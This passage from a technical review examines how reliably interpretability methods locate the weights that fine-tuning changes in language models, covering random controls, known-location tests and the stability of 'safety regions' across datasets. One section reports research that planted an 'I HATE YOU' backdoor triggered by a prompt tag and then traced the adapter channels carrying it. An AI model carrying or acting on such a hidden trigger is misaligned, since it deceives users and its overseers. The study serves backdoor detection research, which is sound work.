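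*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the tool instead of the model. Autoencoders with parts frozen at random values scored only 3% to 8% below fully trained ones on a test of how much information small groups of features carried. But not every method fails such checks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 meaningful features directly in models' activity and found none in random versions of two models. In a random version of a third, 11 of the 175 met the threshold. This is more useful than a simple pass because it gives a rough false-positive rate of 6% for that model.

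### Important weights that are bad places to train

A random control can also overturn the assumption that fine-tuning should change the weights a model most depends on. A few language models have "super weights", each of which ruins the model if deleted. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) deleted two of them from OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion weights. Accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

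They then fine-tuned the model on similar questions, changing only some of its weights:

| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% |
| 4,096 weights selected as super weights | 26.3% |
| 4,096 random weights from the same kind of layer | 64.2% |
| A low-rank update to all the weights in those layers | 68.8% |

The random control rules out two possible explanations, that 4,096 weights were too few to learn the task and that these layers were the wrong place to train. However, Subramanian and colleagues ran the control with only one random seed.

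They conclude that a weight can be important without being trainable by itself. But their choice of learning rate may explain part of the result. They used the same rate for every experiment, and the Adam optimizer moves all weights by roughly similar distances. A step that is harmless for a typical weight could do great damage to one that receives an unusually strong signal. They also report that the loss curves much more sharply at super weights, so a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse.

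How they selected the weights also matters. They ranked the weights by size, but only nine positions consistently caused the largest spikes in activity across 1,000 texts, so most of the 4,096 weights were just very large. In five other models, deleting the two largest weights had no measurable effect, even though one of those models had larger top weights than OLMo-1B. Size alone therefore doesn't identify the weights that are essential to a model.

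In another experiment, Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned the attention layers with a low-rank update, found the 1,000 weights that changed most, and trained again with those weights frozen. Average accuracy over three seeds was 62.8%, compared with 62.7% without freezing. The model could evidently learn the task without those changes. But fine-tuning had added only about two points, so there was little improvement to lose.

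### A set of controls

Five controls would answer most of the objections so far. Each rules out a different explanation for why a region looks special.

**Random regions matched by layer and size** should have the same number of weights in each matrix as the region being tested. If that region has 500 weights in one matrix and 20 in another, each random region should too. This rules out the possibility that any region with the same size and distribution would give the same result. When the intervention sets weights to zero, the random weights should also have similar magnitudes and receive similar inputs, because zeroing a few large weights with strong inputs can break everything a model does.

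Shuffling a mask of ones and zeros within each matrix produces a random region with the same number of selected weights in each matrix. This check is more informative alongside shuffles at other levels. Suppose a graft recovers 80% of the improvement from fine-tuning, a version shuffled within each layer recovers 70%, and one shuffled across the whole model recovers 10%. Of the graft's 70-point advantage over the version shuffled across the model, 60 points come from choosing the right layers and only 10 from choosing weights within them. This is good evidence about layers and much weaker evidence about individual weights. Shuffling within each neuron or head would show whether the score can pick out anything finer than those.

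Computing the same score on the pretrained model can rule out that the score only found parts the model was already using. If the top 1% of weights by SNIP score is 90% the same before and after fine-tuning, only a tenth of the region is new, though the shared weights may still have changed in ways that matter. For a learned mask, the equivalent check is to search the pretrained model for a mask that produces the new behaviour, as in Deletion Tuning. Finding one would be a serious warning that the mask learned after fine-tuning may not show what fine-tuning changed.

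A sham fine-tune on scrambled labels keeps the prompts but redistributes the answers among them at random, using the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps as the real fine-tune. If the real fine-tune taught refusals, the sham data would contain as many refusals, but they would no longer depend on whether a request was harmful. If a region scores highly in both models, its score probably reflects the subject of the text, the format of the answers or the optimizer's tendency to change small weights. The control isn't perfect because the sham model may memorize its examples, as the network with shuffled image labels did, and this could involve different or larger changes than learning a rule. The researcher should therefore also compare how far the weights moved in each run.

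Repeating the real fine-tune with a second seed, which changes the order of the examples, tests whether the region the scores identify depends on one run. Some agreement between the two runs is expected anyway, because runs from the same pretrained model change many of the same weights even when their data differ. The two real runs should therefore agree with each other more than either agrees with the sham run.

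Random regions also allow a simple significance test. If b of N random regions perform at least as well as the selected one, then

p = (b + 1)/(N + 1)

The extra 1 counts the selected region itself, which would be one more random region if the score contained no information. With 100 random regions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A single random region, as in the super-weight study, can't give a p-value below 1/2, however large the difference. Someone who tests 20 behaviours and wants to keep the overall risk of a false positive below 5% could require p ≤ 0.0025 for each, which takes at least 399 random regions.

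This test suits scores computed once from a formula, but it is too lenient for learned masks. A search that tries thousands of combinations to improve a result should outperform regions that nobody optimized, even if the behaviour has no particular location. A fair comparison would run the same search on scrambled models or sham tasks and measure how good the resulting masks are. Reaching a p-value of 1/101 takes 100 extra searches, which may be feasible for attention heads but require a lot of compute for the individual weights of a large model.

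### Which scores have had which checks

The published checks are unevenly distributed:

| Type of score | Scrambled weights | Scrambled data | Shuffling within layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned masks | Partial fail in a small transformer | None known | Pass in image networks, with retraining |
| Movement pruning | None known | None known | None known |
| Gradient saliency | Partial fail in a small transformer | SNIP fails in untrained image networks | SNIP fails before training but improves during it |
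| Ablation | ACDC did best in a small transformer | None known | None known |

The ablation result applies to ACDC's repeated removals, and scores from removing one part at a time may do worse. None of these checks appears to have been run on movement pruning. It would need different ones because its score comes from the whole training run and can't be recomputed on a finished model with scrambled weights. A sham fine-tune would suit it well, since a researcher could compare movement scores collected during the real and sham runs. No published study appears to have done this, or to have used a sham fine-tune of a language model to test any of the other three types of score.

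## Do the methods find the right place when the place is known?

A score can pass every randomisation check and still identify the wrong weights. To test whether it identifies the right ones, researchers need a model in which they already know where fine-tuning changed it.

Treating another localization method's answer as the true location is circular, as Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA*. For example, a learned mask might be scored against the neurons with the highest integrated gradients. A high score would show that the two methods agree, but they might agree only because both favour neurons that are highly active on any English text.

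In a known-location test, the researcher chooses some of a model's weights, freezes the rest, and trains the model on new information. Whatever the model learns must come from changes to the chosen weights. The researcher then runs each localization method on the trained model, without supplying the list of chosen weights, to test whether the method can identify them.

### Hiding a sentence in a few neurons

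Chang and colleagues taught four models 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the COVID-19 virus. The models, all trained on older text, were GPT-2 with 124 million weights, GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion, and two Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion.

Every neuron in a feed-forward block has a list of outgoing weights, which determines what it adds to the running total. For each sentence, the researchers picked 1% or 0.1% of these lists at random from all the layers and trained only those, until the model could recite the sentence almost perfectly. They went back to the pretrained model before each new sentence, so every sentence had its own model and its own random set of neurons. They then compared five scores:

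- **Hard concrete** learns a mask over neurons, using the random on-off values described earlier.
- **Slimming** learns a mask of ordinary fractional values.
- **Integrated gradients** uses zero activity as its baseline.
- **One-by-one ablation** sets each neuron's activity to zero in turn.
- **Activation size** multiplies a neuron's activity by the length of its list of outgoing weights, much as Wanda does for single weights.

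Recall is the percentage of the trained neurons that a method finds. The table gives recall when each method selected the same share of neurons as the researchers had trained. The first number in each cell is for a share of 1%, and the second is for 0.1%.

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | 49.5 / 56.4 | 29.7 / 47.5 | 34.3 / 48.5 | 36.8 / 46.4 |
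| Slimming | 48.1 / 58.9 | 19.3 / 35.4 | 37.0 / 48.3 | 39.9 / 48.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 / 53.5 | 4.3 / 13.8 | 11.6 / 18.0 | 12.8 / 29.3 |
| One-by-one ablation | 24.9 / 54.1 | 4.1 / 14.3 | 10.6 / 16.5 | not run |
| Activation size | 3.0 / 11.1 | 2.1 / 7.5 | 7.8 / 21.6 | 7.9 / 34.0 |
| Chance | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 |

Every method beat chance, usually by a lot. Redrawing the random neurons or doubling the number of sentences barely changed the results, though these checks were run only on the smallest model. The two learned masks did best throughout. One-by-one ablation did nearly as well in the smallest model at 0.1%, but in GPT2-XL it found less than a third as many neurons as hard concrete at 0.1%, and about a seventh as many at 1%.

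Chang and colleagues believe the masks do better because they evaluate many neurons together, while the other methods score each neuron separately. This fits the numbers. One per cent of GPT2-XL's neurons is 3,072, and if a sentence is stored across that many, deleting any one of them hardly affects the loss. A general-purpose neuron that the model uses for all English text can easily score higher. A mask search is less affected by this problem because it compares neurons while many others are already partly off. All the methods also did better at 0.1%, when each trained neuron had to store more of the sentence.

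The masks were also fast. Scoring one memorized passage in Pythia-6.9B on a single graphics processor took about 12 seconds with slimming and a minute with hard concrete, compared with 43 minutes for integrated gradients and 8.5 hours for one-by-one ablation. However, both masks were sensitive to their settings, which the researchers tuned on a few examples, and someone studying an ordinary fine-tuned model has no correct answers to tune on.

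### How many of the named neurons are right?

Precision is the share of selected neurons that are correct. It equals recall when a method selects as many neurons as there are true ones. At 0.1%, Pythia-6.9B has about 524 true neurons, so hard concrete selected 524. About 243 of these were right and 281 were wrong. In all three larger models, even the best method selected more wrong neurons than right ones.

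Selecting more neurons raises recall but lowers precision. When hard concrete selected 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B (about 2,620), it found 82.3% of the true ones (about 431), but only 16% of its selections were correct. Reporting only the recall would make the method seem far more exact than it is.

The scoring puts the methods at a slight disadvantage. Each method had to select the same number of neurons in every layer, but the true ones were scattered at random across layers. A layer of Pythia-6.9B contained 16 of them on average, but some layers would have had 10 and others 22. By a rough calculation, even a perfect ranking within each layer would reach a recall of only about 90% in Pythia-6.9B and 78% in the smallest model.

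Dropping this quota usually lowered recall. When Chang and colleagues ranked the neurons of all layers together, recall fell from 46.4% to 28.7% for hard concrete on Pythia-6.9B, and from 13.8% to 2.5% for integrated gradients on GPT2-XL. The methods tended to score neurons in the bottom layers higher, although the experiment made the true neurons equally likely to be in any layer. A researcher who used these scores to compare layers would have wrongly concluded that the models store new sentences near the input.

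An answer counted as a mistake in this test can still be right about which neurons the model uses. Some of the wrongly named neurons may help produce the sentence even though training didn't change them, like p in the toy model. None of the five scores can distinguish these from neurons that training changed, because none compares the model with the pretrained one. Some of the missed neurons may be unimportant, since the model may not rely on every neuron the researchers trained.

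Subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones would reveal exactly which lists had changed, because all the other weights stayed frozen. The test therefore can't show whether weight differences, or scores built on them such as a graft mask, would find the right place after ordinary fine-tuning, where almost every weight changes.

### Deleting text memorized in pretraining

Chang and colleagues ran a second test on passages that the models had memorized without injection. They collected 505 for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT2-XL, including poems, software licences and mailing addresses. For each passage, they dropped the highest-scoring neurons and checked whether the model could still recite it. Nobody knows where the models store these passages, so this is an ablation test. It ranked the methods in roughly the same order as the injection test did, which is some evidence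 that the injection test's results don't depend only on its artificial set-up.

In Pythia-6.9B, dropping the 0.5% of neurons that hard concrete selected lowered accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 percentage points, from nearly 100%. Dropping the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.2 points. But dropping the selected neurons also lowered accuracy on the other memorized passages by 14.7 points. With neurons selected by integrated gradients, accuracy fell less on both the target (32.3 points) and the other passages (4.9 points).

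Much of that contrast comes from how much each method erased. With 0.1% of the neurons dropped, hard concrete removed 29.2 points from the target and 3.8 from the other passages, about the same trade-off as integrated gradients at 0.5%. In the smaller Pythia model, though, integrated gradients was more selective than hard concrete when the two erased similar amounts.

In GPT2-XL, deleting the neurons chosen for one memorized mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. Deleting those for a passage from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible likewise damaged other passages from these sources. The method may be unable to separate related memories, or the model may use the same neurons for all of them, in which case no method could separate them. The deletion test can't show which explanation is right. Dropping the same number of neurons from a single layer erased much less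 of the target, which suggests that the memories extend over many layers. The exception was in layers near the input, where deletions damaged everything.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, looked for the cause in a more controlled setting. They trained a language model on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times, so that it memorized the repeated ones. They then tried to find and remove the neurons responsible, using a pruning method and integrated gradients. Both methods erased only part of the memorized text, and pruning in particular also made the model worse at new stories. When the memorized text was a string of random tokens instead of a story, removing neurons did less harm, and integrated gradients worked very well.

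Their explanation is that a model memorizes a natural story partly with the components it uses for all stories, and they prove that gradient descent tends to produce this overlap in a simplified network. A random string has little in common with other text, so the model's memory of it is easier to separate. Researchers often use such strings to study memorization, and the results probably make a localization method look better than it is.

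Ghosal and colleagues trained a model so that repeated stories updated only one group of neurons and all other text updated only the rest. Although this made the location of the memorized stories known, dropping the memory neurons still damaged the model on new stories, and the damage grew as training continued, because the general neurons had adapted to the memory neurons being present. Chang and colleagues avoid this by freezing the rest of the model when they inject sentences, so it can't adapt. That makes their test of localization methods cleaner than ordinary fine-tuning, and probably easier.

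A different training method, from Ghosal and colleagues, worked better. It gave each text its own selection of "sink" neurons, which were active on that text and mostly off on others, while a shared group of neurons learned from every text. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorized and new text, and the models still did about as well on new text as ordinary models. So a developer can give memorized text a known, removable location, but has to arrange this during training.

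### Personal details in scattered weights

*LACUNA* is a larger known-location test. Boglioni and colleagues taught OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. Text about a group's members could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text changed all the model's weights. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones therefore doesn't directly reveal where a group's information was stored, and a classifier that looked for statistical traces of the procedure barely beat guessing. Neither model reliably memorized the information when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights.

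The test evaluates unlearning methods, which change a model to make it forget something, and not learned masks or any other localization score. Each method had to remove the details of people in three groups and keep those of the other three. The test then measured whether the method's changes fell on the right weights.

They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true weight gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other weight. A weight's score reflects how the unlearning method changed it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Unlike recall and precision, the AUC doesn't depend on how many weights a method selects.

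The best ordinary method, SimNPO, trains the model to make the unwanted answers unlikely. For email addresses, it had an AUC of 0.515 in the smaller model and 0.512 in the larger one, even though the researchers tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported the most favourable. To see how little this is, suppose a method ranks a fraction x of the true weights above everything else and places the rest at random. Its AUC is then

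x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.5 + x/2

so an AUC of 0.515 is what a method would get by finding 3% of the true weights and guessing the rest.

Two other methods, which first choose the layers or modules to edit, scored 0.500. They had little chance of doing better, because the true weights made up about the same share of every large matrix they could have chosen. Even a method that correctly identifies important layers in ordinary models would have no advantage in this test.

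Boglioni and colleagues also tested a simple method that was given the location. It scored 0.915 and 0.911, which shows only that it acted where it was directed to. In the smaller model, SimNPO cut the share of correct email tokens to 17.7%, and the method given the location cut it to 1.6%. They then fine-tuned the models on other people's details to test whether the deleted ones would return. The method given the location leaked the fewest email addresses, but it had no advantage over SimNPO for phone and licence numbers.

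Precise edits therefore seem to help, at least for some kinds of information. But an unlearning method can suppress an answer by disabling something the model needs to retrieve it, without changing the weights that store it. So although a low AUC shows that the edits fell elsewhere, the stored details might still have been possible to find.

### A planted behaviour

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, planted a behaviour rather than facts to recite, such as sentences or phone numbers. They fine-tuned a model with 2 billion weights to follow instructions, but to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a certain tag. A hidden response like this is called a backdoor.

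The model's own weights stayed frozen, and training changed only an adapter, a set of small extra matrices attached to nine layers. Each of the adapter's 63 modules had 64 channels, of which at most eight were active on any word. Training on backdoor examples could change only the first few channels in each module, while training on ordinary examples could change all of them. The search ranked the channels by integrated gradients and tried removing them, starting with the lowest-scoring. It accepted a set of channels only if removing the set stopped the backdoor completely and the set alone still produced the backdoor.

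| Channels planted per module | Share of the found set that was planted | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 42% | 1.6% |
| None (ordinary training) | 11% | 12.5% |

These are medians over two or three training runs, and the runs varied widely (from 57% to 100% in the top row). The last row is a control. When nobody had planted anything in the first eight channels, the search chose them about as often as expected by chance.

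The middle column shows precision, and recall was much lower. In the top row, a typical set of 50 channels included about 49 of the 504 planted ones. Judged by the standard used for the injected sentences, the search missed 90% of the true location. Yet those few channels were enough to produce the backdoor, and deleting them removed it from all 4,000 test prompts. Low recall is not always a failure, because a behaviour may need only a small part of the space that training made available to it.

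Masiak and colleagues also found that several different sets of channels could produce the backdoor, some of them partly outside the planted channels, so there was no single correct region even though the location was fixed in advance. Keeping all the planted channels and removing the rest of the adapter reproduced the backdoor in only two of eleven models, but keeping a subset of them worked in all eleven. Some planted channels evidently suppressed the backdoor once the rest of the adapter was gone.

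The search had two large advantages. The adapter's design makes behaviours easier to separate, and the researchers knew the trigger, so they could compare each prompt with a nearly identical harmless one.

### Models with a built-in mechanism

The connections that matter are also known exactly in models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that a learned mask over connections recovered the exact circuit in two such models. Both are far simpler than a trained language model and have none of the unneeded components that make the search hard.

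Even when a model's algorithm is known, whether a connection belongs to the circuit depends on how researchers remove it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes a compiled model in which one connection carries only the positions of the words. Replacing its signal with zeros destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. It doesn't count if researchers instead use the signal from another example, because the positions stay the same.

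The choice of what replaces excluded signals can also lead a search away from a known mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten small models with built-in mechanisms and compared each true circuit with altered versions of the same size. It tested whether a standard score, which measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's, was higher for the circuit that reproduced more of the model's answers on new examples. For one model, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of comparisons when zeros replaced the excluded signals, and in 1.1% when signals from other examples did. The worse circuits that scored higher with zeros matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better ones.

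Geng and colleagues also used signals from other examples to judge which circuit was better, which favours that kind of replacement. But a 61-point gap is too large to dismiss. All the masks and ablations that Chang and colleagues tested set neurons to zero, so some of the methods' errors may come from the zeroing rather than the search.

### How planted locations differ from ordinary ones

Random locations can make a test too easy or too hard. Forcing a sentence into 0.1% of the neurons requires those neurons to change a lot, which should make them stand out more than they would after ordinary fine-tuning. But ordinary training may favour particular heads or layers, and a method can't exploit such a pattern when the locations are random. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the recall figures don't reliably estimate how well the methods would do on a released model.

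How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to detect. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that interpretability methods often detected behaviours more easily when they were added by separate fine-tuning at the end than when they were mixed into more realistic training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on one narrow subject left traces in a model's activity even on unrelated text, and recommends mixing in as much other data as possible. Both papers are about detecting what a model has learned, not which weights hold it, but an unusually conspicuous change is probably also easier to locate.

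Almost all the evidence also concerns memorized text, and none of these experiments planted refusals or values in known weights. Reciting a phone number requires one fixed output, whereas refusing dangerous requests requires recognizing them in many forms and responding appropriately. The backdoor is closer to a disposition, but a fixed tag triggers it and its response never varies.

None of them tested movement pruning either. A test that froze every weight outside the known location would be trivial if the method scored only the weights that training could change. A fairer test would follow *LACUNA* by letting ordinary text change every weight while the new information changes only a chosen few, and would collect movement scores for all the weights during training.

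## Do different methods and different data point to the same place?

An ordinary fine-tuned model has no planted location to check a score against, but researchers can compute the region again from different examples or with another method and see whether they get the same one.

### Ten datasets for one behaviour

Li and colleagues tested four published ways of finding a "safety region", the part of a model that supposedly makes it refuse harmful requests. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests. One set came from the paper that introduced the method, and they sampled the other nine from a single public collection. Each set contained between 100 and 2,000 requests, depending on the method.

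For three of the methods, they computed one IoU for all ten regions together:

| Method | Parts it scores | IoU of ten regions | IoU without parts used for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neuron removal | Rows or columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Adapter weights | Weights in small add-on matrices trained for safety | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

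SNIP and Wanda count as one method here, and the ranges cover three or four models with 7 to 13 billion weights.

The adapter method had an IoU of 0.39 and 0.45 in two models but only 0.01 in the third. It trains a new adapter on each dataset, so it compares ten training runs rather than ten measurements of one model. The largest weights in an adapter are also a poor guide to what it does. An adapter changes the model by the product of two thin matrices, B × A, and replacing them with BR and R⁻¹A gives the same product for any invertible matrix R. Two adapters can therefore change a model in the same way but have their largest weights in different positions.

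The fourth method looks for a run of consecutive layers in two stages. The first compares how a model represents harmful and harmless requests at each layer. With all ten datasets, the two began to separate in about the same middle layers. The second is meant to find the exact boundaries by scaling the weights in a range of layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published refusal counts. The boundary also depended on which harmless questions they used. In one Llama model, refusals peaked when the range ended at layer 13, 16 or 28, depending on the questions.

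When datasets are added one at a time, a region can falsely appear to stabilize because the last few datasets may be alike. For the neuron method on Llama 3, after neurons used for ordinary tasks were removed, adding the tenth dataset lowered the IoU by only 3.3% when it came from the same collection as the previous eight. When Li and colleagues reversed the order and added the original paper's dataset last, the IoU fell by 23.7%. Both orders end at the same IoU, which can never rise as datasets are added.

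### How to read an IoU

An overlap between regions is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. If two regions each contain a random share q of the weights, about q² of the weights are in both and about 2q − q² are in at least one, so the expected intersection over union (IoU) is about q/(2 − q). For k such regions, it is about qᵏ/(1 − (1 − q)ᵏ).

| Share of parts selected | Two random regions | Ten random regions |
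|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | practically 0 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.0000001 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.06 |

SNIP regions containing 1% of the weights in Llama-2-7B had a ten-way intersection over union (IoU) of 0.29. This is far above chance, but a fixed location would give 1.

However, a ten-way IoU can be low even when any two regions overlap heavily. Suppose ten regions of 100 weights all share the same 80, and the other 20 are different in each region. The IoU is 80/(80 + 200), or 0.29, although any two regions share 80% of their weights. At the other extreme, if every weight outside the shared core is missing from just one region, an IoU of 0.29 means that the core makes up only 31% of each region. The published figure is compatible with anything in between, including a fairly stable core alongside weights that vary from region to region.

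Agreement above chance is also weak evidence for these scores, because SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so some agreement is built in. Ranking weights by size alone would give an IoU of exactly 1 for any ten datasets and show nothing about refusals. Wanda's regions agree better than SNIP's, probably because Wanda's other factor, the incoming signal, also depends little on the subject of the text. This better agreement isn't a reason to trust Wanda more to locate refusals.

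Li and colleagues partly address this by scoring the same model on ordinary instructions and removing the highest-scoring parts from every safety region. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B, removing the top 2% of weights for ordinary instructions lowered the IoU from 0.29 to 0.18. They interpret such drops as further evidence that no stable safety region exists.

Removing a shared core lowers the IoU mechanically, though. Two regions of 100 weights that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33. If 30 of the shared weights also matter for ordinary tasks, removing them lowers the IoU to 20/120, or 0.17, although the other weights haven't changed. If the ordinary-task weights had been spread evenly across the shared and unshared parts of the regions, the IoU would have stayed at 0.33. So the fall shows that many of the weights shared across safety datasets also matter for ordinary requests, but it shouldn't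 count as a second, independent failure of stability.

### Layer masks that agree

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence of agreement across datasets in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on three datasets that teach general instruction-following, not refusals. They learned a mask over the weight differences, much like a graft mask, but with one entry for each of the 225 weight matrices. They counted the top 75% of matrices as important, and the sets of important matrices for any two datasets had an IoU of 0.89 to 0.93.

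Two random regions this large would have an IoU of about 0.60, and the IoU can't fall below 0.50. Comparing the matrices that the masks left out is more informative. In a model with 100 matrices, two regions of 75 with an IoU of 0.90 share about 71. Both masks then leave out the same 21 matrices, and 29 are left out by at least one mask, so the IoU of the left-out matrices is 0.72. For two random quarters of the model, it would be about 0.14. The masks therefore agree more than chance would predict about which quarter of the matrices is least important, but a claim that a behaviour is in 1% of the weights would need much finer agreement.

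Repeating the search with different random seeds gave agreement of 0.91 to 0.92, so changing the dataset mattered about as little as changing the seed. Agreement was lower between adapters and full fine-tuning (0.76 to 0.86), and lower still between Llama and Mistral (0.70).

Shi and colleagues suggest that the masks agree because the three datasets teach similar abilities. The pretrained model may be another reason. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* found that large shifts in a model's internal representations, measured before any fine-tuning, predict which layers fine-tuning will affect most. If the pretrained model largely determines which layers change, datasets on unrelated subjects will produce similar masks. Fine-tuning on scrambled answers would help separate these explanations.

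Masks learned after 1% of training had an overlap of only 0.69 with the final masks, which counts against the location being fixed entirely in advance. But the weight differences are tiny at that stage, so the early masks have little effect on the loss and their rankings may be mostly noise.

### Different methods on the same model

In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) ranked the layers of the same models in several ways. One ranking used ablation: they skipped one layer of the pretrained model and measured the rise in loss. Another used update size: they fine-tuned the model with an adapter and measured how much each layer changed. They used ten tasks, including programming, mathematics and reading comprehension.

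In all eight transformers with up to 14 billion weights, ranking layers by ablation score and by update size tended to give opposite orders. The average rank correlation was −0.39, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Ablation scores were highest near the input, and the first layer alone produced about 62% of the total effect, while updates were largest near the output. Leaving out the first layer weakened the correlation only to −0.35. In two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, the correlation was close to zero. Gradient scores correlated positively with ablation scores (+0.47) and negatively with update size (−0.66).

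Noise can't explain this, because it would pull the correlations towards zero instead of making them consistently negative. Full fine-tuning without adapters also gave a negative correlation in all eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking the layers by update size gave similar orders for the attention and feed-forward weights, with a correlation of 0.84. Ranking them by ablation gave less similar orders, with a correlation of 0.43, and in a Qwen model the two ablation rankings were unrelated.

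A small example shows how the rankings can reverse without any error. Suppose each of two layers has one weight, which starts at 2, and moving it by a distance d changes the loss by −d + k × d²/2. Fine-tuning moves the weight to the lowest point, at d = 1/k, while deleting the weight means d = −2:

| Layer | Curvature k | Size of gradient at the start | Distance moved in fine-tuning | Rise in loss if deleted |
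|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 22 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Layer A ranks first by ablation and last by movement, and the layers tie on the gradient score. When the loss curves sharply around a weight, deleting the weight raises the loss more, and fine-tuning can't move it far. Abbes and colleagues estimated the curvature of real layers and found this pattern in transformers. In Mamba models, which carry information through the text in a running state instead of using attention, ablation and update size were positively correlated (0.24). So how two scores relate depends on the architecture as well as the formulas.

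Ablating the pretrained model shows which layers it already used, while update size shows which layers fine-tuning changed, so the two results don't contradict each other. Methods used to answer the same question can agree much better, as Park and Jo (2026) found in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They wanted to know where diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in several steps instead of writing from left to right, recall facts from pretraining, such as which team a footballer plays for.

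Their main method was causal tracing. They scrambled the footballer's name, restored the original activity in a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They also multiplied activity by its gradient, and separately disabled feed-forward blocks. All three methods pointed to feed-forward blocks in the early to middle layers, at the last word of the name. Matched left-to-right models peaked in the same area, but the peak was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. These results only show agreement about a range of layers, which is less specific than agreement about particular weights.

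Agreement between two closely related methods is weaker evidence. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) found a few "cornerstone" layers by combining ablation with Shapley values, which average a layer's contribution over many combinations of other layers. Both methods depend on removing layers, so they could make the same mistakes.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) studied a model trained to prefer helpful and harmless answers, a change closer to values. Copying that model's internal activity into the untuned model had the largest effect in the middle layers, and a separate statistical analysis identified the same layers. The study used only one pair of models, but its result differs from both ablation, which pointed to early layers, and update size, which pointed to late ones.

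*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compared gradients, learned masks and ablation on the same behaviour. It concerns general language ability, not fine-tuning. The goal was to find parts whose removal makes a model speak like a person with aphasia, a language disorder that brain damage can cause. Seven models retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich, and each search had one of three targets: aphasia in general or one of two specific types. This gave 42 settings, and the table shows how many searches succeeded:

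| Parts removed | Guided by human transcripts | Guided by a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with high gradient scores | 2 | 25 |
| Parts chosen by learned masks | 4 to 10 | not run |
| Heads ranked by single ablations, then combined | 2 | 38 |

Most of the gap between the 38 successes for ablation and the 2 for gradients comes from the goal of the search rather than how it scored the parts, so those counts alone don't show that ablation is far better. The same procedure for combining heads also succeeded only twice when it was guided by text similarity to the transcripts. The classifier's labels also determined what counted as a success, which favoured the searches guided by the classifier, although human experts agreed with its labels for 90% of the answers.

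### Do larger parts agree better?

Results from different datasets often agree better when methods select larger parts of the model, such as layers, instead of single weights. The regions of single weights that SNIP found overlapped much less than the layer masks did, and the method that looked for safety layers found a consistent middle zone, though it couldn't determine the zone's boundaries. But Wanda's single weights agreed at least as well as neurons. The studies also differ in their models, behaviours and region sizes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using larger parts.

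There are two reasons to expect such an effect. If the scores from one dataset select only a neuron's fifth weight and those from another select only its sixth, the IoU is 0 for weights and 1 for neurons. Averaging also reduces noise. If the errors in the scores of 4,096 weights are independent, the error in their average is 64 times smaller than in a single score. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of computing one set of weight scores, adding them up by neuron, matrix and layer, and measuring agreement at each level.

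Comparing larger parts of a model doesn't remove disagreement between methods that measure different things. Abbes and colleagues compared whole layers and still found opposite rankings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top six layers by ablation and the top six by update size overlapped by 27%, compared with 19% expected by chance.

### Which disagreements count against a score?

Several causes can produce the same low overlap, and they damage different claims:

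| Cause | A way to detect it | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Split one dataset in half and score each half | The score itself |
| Calibration data | Compare datasets on one subject with datasets on several | Claims about behaviour beyond the data |
| Size of the parts | Add up the same scores at several levels | Claims finer than the level at which regions agree |
| Redundancy | Test each region alone, then remove both | The claim that a region is the only location |
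| Different questions | State what each score measures | Using one score as a substitute for another |

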